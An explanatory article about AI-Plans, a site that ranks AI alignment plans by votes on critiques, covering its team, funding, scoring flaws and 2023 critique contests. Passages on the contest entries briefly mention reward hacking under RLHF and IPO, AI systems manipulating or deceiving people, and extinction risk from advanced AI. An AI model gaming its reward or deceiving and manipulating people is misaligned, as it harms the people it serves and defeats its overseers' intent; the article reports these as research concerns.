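# AI-Plans: Kabir Kumar's platform for collecting and critiquing AI alignment plans

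## What AI-Plans is, who runs it and who paid for it

AI-Plans is a website that collects published plans for making AI systems safe and ranks them by the strengths and weaknesses its users identify. Kabir Kumar started it in 2023 with a few volunteers. He has also organised contests for the best critiques of such plans and, since 2025, hackathons and a research programme. In 2026 the project turned towards law. It has always been small, and the gifts it received up to early 2024 total less than $11,000.

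AI-Plans serves the field of AI alignment, which works on getting AI systems to pursue what people want, including when the systems become very capable. A modern AI system learns from examples and rewards rather than having its developers' wishes written into it, and what it learns may differ from what they intended. A small difference may do far more harm in a strong system than in a weak one. Researchers have no agreed solution and pursue many lines of work at once, so AI-Plans uses "alignment plan" for any published proposal, method or research agenda meant to help. Few of these set out a series of steps that ends with the problem solved.

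Two projects from AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme in which volunteer teams work under a project lead, show the range. Nicky Pochinkov (2023) summarised both in *AISC 2024*. SatisfIA, led by Jobst Heitzig, deals with AI agents that try to get as much as possible of whatever their designers told them to pursue, and so may go to extremes. Heitzig proposed agents that aim only to meet limits set in advance, much as a thermostat stops heating once the room is warm enough. Alice Rigg's project would instead give people a way to look inside a system that somebody else has already built. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network does what it does, starting from its smallest components and building up to the whole. To compare the two projects, a reader has to know what each assumes and where it might fail.

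### What Kumar set out to build

Kumar complained in 2023 that this information was scattered across the field. In a short post, *Even briefer summary of ai-plans.com*, he wrote that newcomers often struggled to understand who was working on what, and what each plan's assumptions, strengths and weaknesses were. He wanted one place that showed every plan next to the objections to it. Readers could also see which problems came up most often and which kinds of plan had the fewest.

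He divided the work into three stages. The first was a compendium of most, if not all, alignment plans and their criticisms, which users could add to. He thought it would take about one more week, at about five plans a day. The second stage would score the criticisms and rank the plans based on those scores. He allowed 15 days for that, or a week if things went smoothly. The third stage, two months off, would add monthly cash prizes for the highest-ranking plan and for the users who had earned the most points for their criticisms.

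The estimates were very optimistic. Kumar's short post mentions a target of up to 1,000 plans, which would take 200 days at five a day. When he announced the first contest in July 2023, in *AI-Plans.com 10-day Critique-a-Thon*, the site had more than 100 plans and he still described the first stage as unfinished.

He expected the compendium to help people find plans. The ranking would push users to write good criticisms and show scientists and engineers new to the field which companies had the least problematic plans. He asked who would want to work for the company at the bottom. The prizes would attract talented people who needed some payment to take an interest. Unclaimed prize money for a plan with fewer problems would also support an argument about how hard alignment is.

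By January 2024 the first two stages were working. The team reported more than 100 plans and more than 150 critiques in a funding appeal on Manifund, a website where donors support charitable projects and the proposals and comments are public. Users' votes on the critiques set the order of the plans. A plan's author could choose which critiques to address and post a new version.

Only part of the third stage was in place. Winners of the critique-a-thons, Kumar's contests, received cash, while everyday users of the site earned badges and a place on a leaderboard. The January appeal does not include a monthly prize for the best plan. The software was also less finished than the earlier announcements suggested. In July 2023 Kumar wrote that the site had launched in beta, a nearly complete test version. Six months later the team called the live site an alpha, an earlier and rougher version, and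 was still developing the beta. The team was also rebuilding the site, partly so that users could annotate a plan without signing in to a separate service.

Kumar also had to explain why the field needed another website. The nearest existing one was AISafety.info, a general guide to AI and its risks whose makers were building a conversational agent to answer questions. He called it excellent, but he thought it was not yet a simple way to learn about a particular plan, and it did not try to sort good plans from bad ones, which was the purpose of AI-Plans. The distinction holds up well enough. It also means that AI-Plans took on the harder task, because a ranking, unlike a guide, has to judge people's research to be useful.

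### The team and its advisers

The people working with Kumar changed quickly. His July 2023 proposal on Manifund, *AI-Plans.com Critique-a-Thon $500 Prize Fund Proposal*, listed Jonathan Ng, an alignment researcher, an experienced software tester, a member called Azai with a strong background in mathematics, and a cybersecurity consultant who was also a professor. Kumar described his own experience as helping a start-up grow from nothing to three branches, partly by going door to door. He called the contest and the site "unfunded passion projects".

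Six months later the January appeal named four co-founders, three of them only by first name or pseudonym. Kumar was director and writer, Nathan managed the project and its quality, Koi had experience in cybersecurity and back-end web programming, and Marvel was a developer who had recently won a hackathon. The team wrote that six developers had joined and that a lack of skilled people no longer held the work back. Kumar has stayed in charge since. The *Advisors* page of the Moonshot Alignment Program, the later research programme, lists him as co-founder of AI Plans and leader of its alignment research teams.

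Outside advice came from people with more standing in the field. An earlier appeal on Manifund named four advisers:

- Peter S. Park, a Harvard-trained mathematician and a postdoctoral researcher in Max Tegmark's laboratory at MIT
- Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, head of the AI unit at EffiSciences and leader of the ML4Good training camp
- Linda Linsefors, co-founder of AI Safety Camp and of AI Safety Support
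- Seth Herd, a research associate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience at the University of Colorado Boulder

Herd had taken part in the first critique-a-thon, and Park had agreed to judge it. Linsefors advised AI-Plans, but it is not among the 29 projects in *AI Safety Camp 2024* or the 32 in *AI Safety Camp 10*, her camp's lists for 2024 and 2025, the two years after the site began.

Kumar also reported a good deal of interest from researchers outside the project, and in comments on Manifund he named Tom Everitt of DeepMind, Dan Hendrycks (whom he listed under xAI) and Roman Yampolskiy. He made these reports while raising money, and "interest" may mean only a friendly reply to a message. Some of his reports were more definite. He said that less than a week after he started writing to researchers, one was posting his own plans, another had asked Kumar to post theirs, and a third, Ng,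 had joined the team. Kristen W. Carlson, an alignment researcher, told him she had found several papers through the site.

He also mentioned two sceptics. Their doubts were that alignment is impossible, which would make every plan on the list a failure, and that nobody can really judge a plan that can't be tested. The second doubt challenges the basic purpose of a site built on judging plans, and Kumar wrote that he was looking into both seriously. The funding appeals were more confident. In the earlier one, the team thought the most likely cause of failure was a sudden health crisis for a key member. In January 2024, it named poor coordination and a badly aimed design instead, and called failure "extremely unlikely".

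### The money

The project received four gifts between the summer of 2023 and early 2024. Jaeson Booker, the founder of AI Safety Strategy, paid for the first prize fund. A private donor gave a larger sum outside Manifund. The other two gifts came in response to the January 2024 appeal, one from William MF Baird and the other apparently from Greg Colbourn.

| When | Giver | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
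| Summer 2023 | Booker | $500 | Prizes for the first critique-a-thon |
| Between July 2023 and January 2024 | Private donor | £4,000 (about $5,000) | $2,000 for prizes at the second and third critique-a-thons, the rest for the site |
| Early 2024 | Colbourn (apparently) | $5,000 | Pay for the team, and contest prizes |
| Early 2024 | Baird | $370 | Pay for the team, and contest prizes |

The total is about $10,870, counting the first gift of $500 once. That gift appears under two names, because the team's later appeals credited it to AI Safety Strategy, while Manifund's public record lists it as a donation from an individual, Booker. Both accounts say the money went to the prize fund for the first critique-a-thon. It was not a grant from an established funder. *AI Safety Strategy*, the post that introduced the group, describes an organisation whose workers were volunteers until it could find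 funding of its own.

The two sums of about $5,000 are separate. The team listed the private gift in its January appeal as money it had already received and allocated, while the $5,000 on Manifund came in response to that appeal. Kumar's Manifund account does not show who gave the $5,000 on Manifund, but it was probably Colbourn. Apart from the Manifund staff member who approved the appeal, only he and Baird wrote there that they were backing it and gave their own reasons, and Baird's gift was the $370.

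Together the two replies brought in $5,370. The earlier appeal had asked for $10,000, mostly to pay developers, and seems to have raised nothing, since Kumar's account shows no other donations apart from Booker's. Sums of this size could pay for prizes and some programming but not wages for several people, and the project continued to depend on volunteers. Kumar was still planning around small sums when he later sought donations for the research programme. With more than $2,000, he would sponsor free tickets to an online poster day, at $3 a person. If there was more, he would pay himself a salary of $500 or $1,000 and give something to others who had helped a lot.

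### Why the backers gave

Baird's reasons were close to Kumar's. Baird thought the project gave researchers an efficient way to compare plans and let observers follow progress on alignment.

Austin Chen approved both the prize fund and the January appeal for Manifund. He wrote that the prize fund was within Manifund's scope and did not seem likely to cause harm, and that he liked Kumar's energy and was curious to see how the event would turn out. In January he cited good progress, for instance in the site's design, and said he liked some of the judges chosen for the December 2023 critique-a-thon, naming Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Tetraspace. Kumar thanked him but pointed out that Tetraspace had been a participant and that the design still needed a lot of work. Chen's endorsement is evidence that someone outside the team saw improvement, but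 the specific things he praised were the site's design and the choice of judges, and he did not mention any plan that had improved because of a critique.

Colbourn was also impressed by the team's progress, but he valued the site because it illustrated that there are "basically no viable AI Alignment plans" for avoiding disaster if very powerful AI is only a few years away. He saw this as a reason to pause AI development. The team's stated aim, by contrast, was to speed up alignment research by giving researchers faster and better feedback. Someone could want both, with a pause giving the research time, but the two goals lead to different tests of whether the site works. If every plan on it had serious flaws and no author ever fixed one, the site would still illustrate Colbourn's point, but the team would have failed at its aim.

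Kumar had allowed for Colbourn's use of the site from the start. In 2023 he suggested that the rankings could support regulation against the worst plans, and on his Manifund profile he described his work as organising the field and "making a way to recognize bad ideas". In the January appeal, the team's list of the site's benefits began with showing how many vulnerabilities the current plans had, followed by faster feedback for researchers.

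## How the site ranks plans by votes on critiques

AI-Plans ranks plans using votes on their critiques rather than on the plans themselves, so the ranking is only as good as those votes.

### From a posted plan to a score

People can post their own plans or other people's to the site, and Kumar's team added many of the early ones. Any user can then attach a critique, which must be either a strength or a vulnerability. *Critique-a-Thon of AI Alignment Plans*, AI-Plans' announcement of its December 2023 contest, states that a strength "should indicate how a plan is useful as a solution for alignment" and that a vulnerability should do the opposite. For Heitzig's proposal, a user might post as a strength that an agent with a modest target has less reason to take extreme actions, and as a vulnerability that nobody has yet shown how to choose the limits.

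Other users vote each critique up or down, which gives the critique a score. The team set out the rest of the rule in its January 2024 appeal on Manifund:

plan score = sum of the scores of its strengths − sum of the scores of its vulnerabilities

The site lists the plans from the highest score to the lowest.

In the 2023 post that introduced the site, AI-Plans proposed to rank plans by their total criticism points, with the fewest at the top, and did not include strengths. Any plan in which nobody had found a fault would therefore rank highest, even if nobody had read it. Kumar announced the addition of strengths in a forum reply, apparently between the first contest in August 2023 and the second in September. Since then, plans have been able to rank highly on their merits, at least in principle.

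According to the January appeal, new plans always start at the top, which seems to be a holdover from the old design. There it happened automatically, because zero was the best possible score. New plans still start at zero under the new formula, but plans can now score above zero. Either the site put new plans first by a separate rule, or no older plan had a positive score.

An author who disagrees with the result or wants to improve on it can select the critiques they think they can answer and submit a revised plan. In the 2023 design, the revised plan would quote the selected critiques, and the site would automatically copy over the rest, on the assumption that the author had no solution to them. The feature was working by January 2024, but the team did not say in their description of it then whether the unanswered critiques carried over.

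Neither description includes a check on the answers. An author could select every objection, reply badly to all of them, and have a page with no objections until readers posted them again. When the team has copied a plan from a published paper, the author may also not know that the page exists, let alone want to revise the paper there. The January appeal gives no example of an author revising a plan this way.

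### Why users vote on critiques and not on plans

Kumar started from the view that judging a plan is hard and can go wrong in many ways. He wrote in the AI-Plans post that judging a criticism "might be less complicated". This is plausible, since a plan may run to dozens of pages and rest on several assumptions, while a critique makes one claim that a reader can check against the text.

The January appeal also argued that writing a critique is easier than developing a plan, and that voting on a critique is easier still. A site that includes all three tasks can use people with very different amounts of time and knowledge. The team hoped to turn these contributors' combined work into written feedback and a numerical score.

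This is right about time, but less convincing about quality. A vote takes a second to cast, but a well-founded one requires the voter to have read the plan and understood the critique. Even experts disagree about critiques. AI-Plans' *Review of Alignment Plan Critiques*, which covers the December 2023 contest, reports that one judge gave a critique 9 out of 10 for accuracy and another gave it 2 out of 10 overall.

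Even if every vote is sound, an upvote on a vulnerability may mean that the objection is true or that it is serious, and the formula treats the two alike. A plan with one fatal flaw and four pleasant features can rank well above a plan with two small flaws and no listed strengths. Some contest entrants rated how important their critique would be if true, from 0 to 100, but the published formula does not use that rating. Voters can only express importance by upvoting serious objections and leaving true but trivial ones alone, and the published rules include no instruction to do so.

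### Karma and groups of friendly voters

Votes from users with more karma count for more. A user's karma rises when others upvote their contributions and falls when others downvote them. The January appeal does not give the weights, but suppose, for illustration, that a high-karma user's vote counts for three and a newcomer's for one. If two newcomers upvote a critique and one high-karma user downvotes it, its score is −1.

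Because a new site has no trusted users, Kumar's *Even briefer summary of ai-plans.com* proposed that alignment researchers could link their accounts on platforms such as OpenReview or the AI Alignment Forum and, if a moderator approved, start with a slightly heavier vote. Users would not be able to vote on their own criticisms. Kumar was also considering whether users should be able to spend karma past a certain age, which would then no longer add to the weight of their votes. He hoped this would avoid what he called the "first vote problem" of LessWrong, the discussion forum whose karma system he took as a rough model.

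Users earn karma from votes, and karma gives their own votes more weight, so friends who upvote one another raise both their critiques and their influence over how everyone else's are ranked. Kumar anticipated this in the 2023 post and suggested measuring the correlation between the votes that users gave each other. A perfect or nearly perfect correlation could be grounds for action. He also sketched an automatic version, in which two users whose correlation passed a threshold would lose some of their weight when voting on each other, but said this could be "really complicated to code".

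There is no sign that the team built either version. In January 2024 it described the voting system's karma, leaderboard and badges, but mentioned no check of this kind. The check might not have worked well on a small site. Two people who have voted on each other's work only once or twice can match perfectly by chance, and two careful readers will often agree because they are both right.

### What happens to unread plans

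The more basic problem is with adding the scores together. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, Plan A is new and nobody has reviewed it. Plan B has had many readers, who found a lot to like and slightly more to object to. In the last row, two more users have repeated an objection that already has a score of 5 on B's page, and each copy has received the same votes as the original.

| Plan | Strengths | Vulnerabilities | Score |
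|---|---|---|---|
| A, unread | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, much read | 12 | 15 | −3 |
| B, with one objection posted three times | 12 | 25 | −13 |

A ranks above B in both cases, although nobody knows whether A is any good. The two copies lower B's score by ten points without telling its author anything new. Extra readers can also lower a plan's score. If twice as many people read the original B and vote in the same proportions, its score falls from −3 to −6, though their opinion of it is no worse. Extra readers would raise the score of a plan whose strengths outweighed its vulnerabilities, so they only hurt plans that are already below zero. Those plans most need readers if their authors are to fix them.

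Dividing strength points by total points would remove part of the problem. Strengths make up 12 of B's 27 points, or 44%, and that share stays the same when the number of readers doubles. An unread plan would have no share, and the site could list it separately as unrated. Duplicates would still lower B's share to 32%, so somebody would have to merge them. In 2023, Kumar listed a filter for spam and duplicates as unfinished work, but the January 2024 appeal does not include one among the site's features or planned additions.

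A plan could also rise in the ranking by attracting silly objections. The December announcement excluded critiques with negative scores from the prize count, which implies that a critique's score can fall below zero. If users voted a foolish vulnerability down to −4, subtracting that score would raise the plan's score by 4, unless the site ignores negative scores when calculating the total.

Kumar had an idea for drawing critics to neglected plans. In AI-Plans' *Ranked contributable compendium of alignment plans*, a 2023 funding page, every new plan started with a "bounty" of zero, and critics earned the most points on plans with low bounties. The longer post from the same year had reversed the scale, giving the highest bounty to the plans with the fewest criticism points, and had used it to decide which author should win the monthly prize. Kumar had apparently not settled how the bounty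 would work, and the January 2024 description of the site doesn't mention one.

Kumar also warned on the funding page that if a top-ranked plan looked promising, someone "with more money than caution" might spend heavily on using it to build a superintelligent AI. He was thinking of a plan that had earned its rank, but new plans start at the top, so it might be one that nobody has examined.

### Few critiques, and one plan above zero

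Unread plans are probably common. The site had more than 100 plans in July 2023. In September, AI-Plans announced its second contest and put the number at "180+ AI Safety papers". An appeal on Manifund after that contest listed over 180 alignment plans. The January 2024 appeal listed 100+ plans and 150+ critiques, with no explanation for the lower number of plans. Because "100+" is only a minimum, it doesn't show how many plans had gone, if any.

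Taken at face value, the January figures come to about one and a half critiques per plan, but if the site still held 180 plans, the average was below one. Critiques also tend to be concentrated on a few plans, since the contests asked each participant to pick a few and examine them closely. Many plans must have had one critique or none, so a single upvote could move one of them past dozens of others.

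In a comment on the December announcement, a participant in an earlier contest saw a strong need for a database for quickly checking whether an approach was worth any effort. The commenter, who had helped AI-Plans before and admitted to a likely bias towards optimism, called the site "very rough" and not yet usable for that purpose, but thought it might become usable as critiques and votes accumulated. The commenter also thought the project might fail to gain momentum.

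Later, apparently in 2025, Scott Wofford looked at the ranking and found only one plan with a score above zero. Wofford works on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems in check even if they are not aligned. In reply to a forum post calling for one central AI safety plan, he took this as evidence that the community is good at criticising plans but poor at replacing them. He suggested either a better interface for AI-Plans or a shared plan that critics would have to repair or improve on.

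His reading may be right, but the formula allows several others. "Only one above zero" includes every plan at exactly zero, and those may be plans that nobody has reviewed. Where plans do have critiques, the critics may have looked mainly for faults. Kumar said that the project grew from an idea for a hackathon to disprove alignment plans, and that focus seems to have lasted. AI-Plans' *Weekly AI Alignment Paper Reading Groups*, a later event page, suggested that each participant prepare seven vulnerabilities and four strengths for every paper. If someone posted all eleven and each received one equal vote, the paper would score −3 before any discussion of its merits.

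Another possible explanation is that the plans are as bad as their scores suggest, which was roughly Colbourn's view when he supported the site. Wofford's count can't settle which explanation is right, because it doesn't separate plans at zero from plans below zero or include how many critiques each plan had.

### Ruby's objections and Kumar's replies

Some critics doubted the project before it had any scores. On the 2023 funding page, Austin Chen of Manifund, who later approved the January appeal, declined to fund it from his own grant budget. He wrote that a site for coordinating other people's work is hard to start because it has little to offer until many people use it, but that he was not judging the idea itself. He said that hundreds of users, or a few very passionate ones, might change his mind. He suggested that Kumar write critiques of individual plans and post them on an existing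 forum. Kumar pointed to the early interest from researchers in reply.

Ruby, a member of the LessWrong team, made the most searching comments. Ruby liked the idea and had considered something similar for LessWrong, but agreed with Chen that getting the right people to use the site would be difficult, and added that voting would bring good criticisms to the top only if the first voters had good judgment. Kumar, who posts on the forum as Iknownothing, replied that quite a few researchers were posting plans and that the first contest had drawn more than 40 submissions. This showed some interest in the site but did not address the concern about the first voters' judgment. Karma makes that concern more serious, because the people early voters favour get heavier votes later. Linking researchers' outside accounts would have helped if enough researchers had come to the site.

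Ruby also predicted that many authors would find the criticisms annoying and beside the point, and would not want to be ranked at all. Kumar's reply about researchers posting their own plans only partly answers this, because it covers authors who volunteered but not those whose papers other people had posted.

Ruby also argued that many plans are harder to understand than they look. At least one person had said that it took many hours of conversation with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to understand one of his plans decently well. Ruby was not sure that even the roughly 200-page document on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, had fully conveyed its ideas. If plans are this hard to understand, the people best placed to criticise one are those already working close to it. Ruby imagined a site where authors would list what a reader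 had to know first, but thought the lists might be very long.

Kumar rejected this one outright, calling it "a vulnerability in communication". He wrote that anyone serious about solving the problem should make the effort to explain what the plan is, what it is for and how it works. If the explanation is poor, a critic can say so on the site and the author can improve it. This is reasonable to ask of a finished plan, especially one that a company wants the public to trust, but it is harsher on early research. It also means that a low score may reflect bad writing as easily as a bad idea.

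Ruby's last objection was to the words "plan" and "criticism". Ruby argued that much of the field's research investigates narrow topics that might later be useful as part of a plan. A typical criticism might be that the author makes an assumption that may be false, and the sensible response is to find out whether it is true, not to rewrite the plan without it. Ruby suggested testing the format on the long published dialogues between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and others, to see how much would fit. Kumar's reply did not address this point. The September 2023 announcement somewhat supports Ruby's objection, since it called the site a platform for alignment plans but counted its contents as papers. In January 2024 the team was planning a rebuild that would have added "sub critiques", which might have provided a place for such discussions.

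Ruby suggested a more modest alternative. A competent person could collect the plans in LessWrong's wiki, giving each plan a page with links to discussions of it. LessWrong already had karma, spam control and many regular readers. Ruby joked about having no self-interest in the proposal. The wiki would have met Kumar's first aim of a single compendium, but it would not have ranked the plans.

The two sceptics Kumar met went further. If alignment is impossible, the order of the plans hardly matters, and if nobody can judge a plan without testing it, votes on critiques record only opinion. The karma system does not solve the second problem, because users earn trust when other users agree with them, and no later result shows who was right.

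### Who runs the ranking, and the site now

One forum user who went through the site could not find out how it ranked plans, who had created it, or who curated or moderated it, and suggested that the site include this information. AI-Plans replied that new writers were going to produce an up-to-date "About Us" page, that its newsletter had some older information, and that the team was mainly busy with a rebuild. The site had lacked moderation from the beginning. In 2023 Kumar listed moderators among the things it was missing, and he hoped to spend a fifth of the funding he was then seeking on them.

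The reading groups drew papers from the AI-Plans collection and gave a beta address as their source, so some version of the rebuilt site did appear. In March 2026, a directory of AI safety organisations still described AI-Plans as a ranked and scored compendium of alignment plans and their problems, open to user contributions. It also listed regular hackathons. The latest available counts of plans and critiques are from January 2024.

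## How the critique-a-thons worked and what the judges found

AI-Plans held three critique-a-thons, in August, September and December 2023. Kumar wanted them to set a high standard for feedback on the site. Outside experts also judged critiques from the events, and their marks from December are the best available test of his view that critiques are easier to judge than plans.

### Ten days in August

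The first contest began on 1 August and followed a schedule that Kumar posted on Manifund. Participants spent the first two days listing all the ways an alignment plan could go wrong. On the third and fourth days, they each picked a few plans and matched each plan with up to five of the listed problems. For each problem, they had to cite evidence from the plan and state, as a percentage, how confident they were that the problem applied.

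From the fifth day to the eighth, participants debated in pairs. One partner defended a proposed vulnerability while the other questioned it. They swapped sides on the sixth day and changed partners on the eighth. AI-Plans later said that swapping helped people who knew less about a topic, because they could borrow a better-informed partner's points the next day and hear the replies. Participants spent the last two days commenting on each other's reasoning, and a week of judging followed.

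There were five prizes, from $200 for the winner down to $50 for each of two honourable mentions. The announcement, *AI-Plans.com 10-day Critique-a-Thon*, set five criteria. A critique had to be accurate, meaning that it represented the plan correctly, as well as precise, clear, backed by evidence and new. Kumar planned to judge the entries with members of his team, a master's student in computer science and some alignment researchers.

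Twenty people had signed up by Kumar's last count. They produced more than 40 critiques, of which 11 reached the final round. Kumar then asked on LessWrong for more people to judge the finalists. Park, Aishwarya G (who taught a course on AI governance) and some independent researchers had already helped.

The list from the first two days outlasted the contest. Kumar called it the "Broad List of Vulnerabilities" and said several people had told him how useful it was. It is a checklist of general ways a plan can fail, drawn from existing research and the participants' own ideas. Its entries were probably stock sentences that could apply to many plans. In December, two people criticising the same DeepMind paper opened with an identical sentence about the plan's reward functions not accurately reflecting human values. A third critique began with a similarly general line about plans that neglect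 the risk of AI systems manipulating people.

A checklist gives newcomers somewhere to start, but it may encourage them to make criticisms that apply to almost any plan. The three December critiques with these openings had three of the four lowest average marks. This is weak evidence against the checklist, because one person wrote two of the three and the judges also found that person's writing hard to follow.

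### Bigger prizes and a shorter contest

The September contest kept most of the August format but doubled the prize fund to $1,000. Participants improved the list of vulnerabilities, made a matching list of strengths, and could then argue for or against either kind of critique. The announced schedule allowed two weeks for judging instead of one.

In December, AI-Plans cut the contest to three days and split the same $1,000 into two pools. It offered $200 to the people who added the most critiques to the site by 16 December. Critiques that users had voted below zero didn't count, but one that nobody had read would. The other $800 was for the best write-ups. Pairs picked a plan that already had critiques, debated one of those critiques for a day, swapped sides and then wrote up their conclusions.

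| Contest | Length | Prizes | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 10 days | $500 | More than 40 submitted |
| September 2023 | About 10 days | $1,000 | More than 70 submitted |
| December 2023 | 3 days | $200 for quantity, $800 for quality | 15 in the published results |

After the September contest, the team wrote in a funding appeal that submissions had grown by 75% "with each round". There had been only two rounds, so there was only one increase. A rise from 40 to 70 submissions is 75%, but both counts were minimums.

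The number of submissions can grow without many people taking part. The participant who called the site "very rough" also wrote that engagement in the previous contest had been very low, and encouraged others to enter, saying anyone with a few hours to spare could make "some easy money". AI-Plans wrote in its January 2024 appeal that participation had continued to increase. The December results list 15 critiques of eight plans, by eight individuals or teams. That total can't be compared directly with the 70 from September because it may include only finished write-ups, and August had only 11 of those.

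### The winning critiques

AI-Plans announced five judges for December: Soares, Park, Segerie, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind, and Robert Miles, who was to judge communication. The published results list the first four and an anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory, but not Miles. The judges did not see the critics' names.

Lorenzo Venieri won with a critique of a DeepMind paper about training language models on people's preferences. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with people choosing the better of two answers. A reward model learns from those choices to score any single answer. The language model is then trained to get high scores without drifting too far from its original behaviour. Venieri explained that this method assumes that scores for single answers can stand in for choices between pairs, and that the reward model will still score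 correctly when the language model writes answers unlike the ones people compared.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model and trains the language model directly on people's choices. This removes the second assumption but keeps the first, which can cause trouble. In the standard formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the gap between the answers' scores, and it reaches 100% only if the gap is infinite. If everyone in the data chose A, even if only one person compared the two, DPO keeps pushing the model towards A and away from B, and the limit on drift stops working. RLHF suffers less from this because its reward model fits the data imperfectly. DeepMind's alternative, IPO, aims for a finite gap, so developers can still control how far the model moves.

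Venieri thought that IPO might therefore ease some known problems with RLHF, such as reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what people wanted. But IPO would probably make it harder to work out what a model had learned to prefer, because researchers would have to examine the whole language model instead of a separate reward model. IPO also doesn't address the difficulty of representing a diverse society in a set of human choices.

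Ramana Kumar gave this critique 9 out of 10 for both accuracy and communication. The anonymous judge also gave it 9 for communication, but only 5 for accuracy, because it mixed useful information with several false or unsupported claims.

Second prize went to NicholasKees and janus for a critique of Cyborgism, a proposal for researchers to use language models to extend their own thinking instead of handing the work to autonomous AI agents. The results also list them as the plan's authors, so AI-Plans apparently rewarded them for criticising their own proposal. Park called the critique very comprehensive. The site was built to provide outside review, which this was not, though authors may know a plan's weaknesses better than anyone.

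The third prize went to Momom2 and AIPanic for their critique of a paper OpenAI had published that month on how people could train AI systems more capable than themselves. To simulate this, OpenAI had a small model label examples and trained a larger model on those labels, including the incorrect ones. The larger model often performed better than the small one.

Momom2 and AIPanic liked this as a way to test ideas and discard weak ones, but thought it justified more research and wasn't a solution. They argued that chess, one of the tests, was too narrow to be informative, and that some of the test material was probably in the models' training data. OpenAI had also added a training term that reinforces the larger model's own confident answers. The critics noted that this assumes a teacher's intention is easier to learn than its particular mistakes. They also thought the early gains might be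 the easy ones.

Segerie agreed with nearly all of this. The anonymous judge found it far too pessimistic, because the larger model had not simply copied its teacher's errors. Soares thought the critics were wrong about chess and had missed the most important objections.

### The third prize and the averages

AI-Plans scored each critique by averaging all the marks it received. Venieri's marks were 9, 9, 8.5, 9, 8, 5, 5, 5 and 9, which average 7.5. The marks for Momom2 and AIPanic were 9, 9, 7, 7, 2, 4 and 6, which average 6.286. Both averages match the published figures.

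However, 6.286 was the fifth highest average, not the third highest as the results claim. A participant called Alvin had written two critiques of a DeepMind and Oxford paper on path-specific objectives, a way of designing an AI agent's goals so that it gains nothing by interfering with certain parts of the world. One covered the method's strengths, and the other argued that a very powerful agent could still upset those parts of the world by accident. The two critiques averaged 6.4 and 6.7 in the same results.

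Averaging by contestant doesn't explain the decision, because Alvin's four critiques average 5.6 and the two by Momom2 and AIPanic average 5.2. A minimum number of judges doesn't explain it either, because two of Alvin's critiques had three judges each, as did the entry that came second. AI-Plans may have had another reason, or may have overlooked Alvin's scores.

The method of averaging also affected the results. Most judges gave each critique two marks, one for accuracy and one for communication, but Soares gave only one. Every mark counted equally, so his opinion had half the weight of theirs. The table shows how the leading critiques, and one lower-placed critique that Soares marked at zero, would have scored under two alternatives: counting each judge equally, and leaving Soares out.

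| Critique | Judges | Published average | Each judge counts once | Without Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venieri on IPO (1st prize) | 5 | 7.5 | 7.25 | 7.81 |
| NicholasKees and janus on Cyborgism (2nd prize) | 3 | 6.9 | 6.58 | 7.38 |
| Alvin on path-specific objectives, weakness | 3 | 6.7 | 5.92 | 7.88 |
| Alvin on path-specific objectives, strengths | 3 | 6.4 | 5.67 | 7.5 |
| Momom2 and AIPanic on OpenAI's paper (3rd prize) | 4 | 6.29 | 5.75 | 7.0 |
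| Alvin on provably safe AI | 2 | 5.5 | 4.13 | 8.25 |

Soares gave the second-placed critique a 5 and the third-placed critique a 2. Without his marks, the second-placed critique's average would rise from the published 6.9 to 7.38 and the third-placed critique would average 7.0, so the three prize-winners would stay in the same order relative to one another. Venieri would no longer have the highest average, though. Alvin's critique of provably safe AI would come first on the marks of a single judge, and his objection to path-specific objectives would also narrowly beat Venieri.

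A critique's chances also depended on who marked it. Soares marked 14 of the 15 critiques and gave them an average of 2.5, while Ramana Kumar marked only five and gave them an average of 7.9. Some marks were missing for good reason. Park declined to mark the critique of provably safe AI because his mentor, Tegmark, had co-written the plan, and he skipped another critique because it cited one of his own papers.

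### Why Soares's marks were so low

The widest split was over that critique of provably safe AI. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed running powerful AI systems only with a mathematical proof that the systems would meet safety requirements. Alvin objected that a proof applies to a simplified description of the world, which may differ from the real one. His example was RowHammer, an attack in which repeatedly reading one part of a memory chip changes data in a neighbouring part, so a program that is correct on paper can still fail. He also thought that proofs about a long series of actions in a complicated setting might be too long to compute, though proofs of "sufficient" safety might be possible.

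Segerie gave this 8.5 for accuracy and called it a good critique that could be more technical. Soares gave it 0, saying it was the wrong critique because no provable statement about a capable AI program would convince people that it was safe. He did not say that the point about RowHammer was false. The August announcement had defined accuracy as representing the plan correctly, which makes a zero hard to justify, but Soares was marking whether Alvin had found the most important objection.

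Soares made much the same complaint about most of the other entries. He called them shallow and said they hardly discussed "notkilleveryoneism", an informal name for the problem of stopping advanced AI from killing everyone. He wanted critics to ask which of the hardest problems a method might help with, and what would happen once the AI became much more capable than the people training it. When one critic did raise deception by AI, Soares gave some credit but noted that people already discuss that danger a lot.

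The other judges mostly marked something narrower. Park praised Alvin's critique of the strengths of path-specific objectives because it explained the paper's contribution and limits concisely. A critique can do that well without mentioning extinction, especially if the paper doesn't mention it. Still, the contest's rules gave Soares some support. They defined a strength as something that made a plan useful as a solution for alignment, which a summary of a paper's benchmarks doesn't address. AI-Plans had also included his essay on how various plans miss the hard parts of the problem in its suggested reading for September.

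Soares did distinguish between entries. He gave his two highest marks, both 5, to the critiques that came first and second, and his marks helped put them ahead of Alvin's. He called Venieri's a fine but short-sighted summary.

### Are critiques easier to judge?

The December marks suggest that some parts of assessing a critique are easy, such as checking whether it is clear and describes the plan correctly. Deciding whether the objection matters is much harder, because that depends on what the reader thinks of the plan and of the alignment problem as a whole.

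Segerie's comments show how a judge's opinion of a plan can affect the mark for a critique of it, a problem Kumar had hoped to avoid. One critique covered Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with feedback from an AI that follows written principles. Segerie gave the critique 3 for accuracy because he thought the critics had not seen how innovative the work was. He also gave 3 for accuracy to a critique that praised a paper on how AI agents learn social rules. He thought the paper was useless and the critic had missed the point. Users face the same problem when they vote on the site, usually with less knowledge than these judges.

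*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a more careful study of expert judgment, tested whether AI models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. To do this, the researchers first had to find out how far human researchers agreed. Because the study didn't test critiques, it can't show whether they are easier or harder to judge than proposals. But it does show how much experienced people in this field can disagree.

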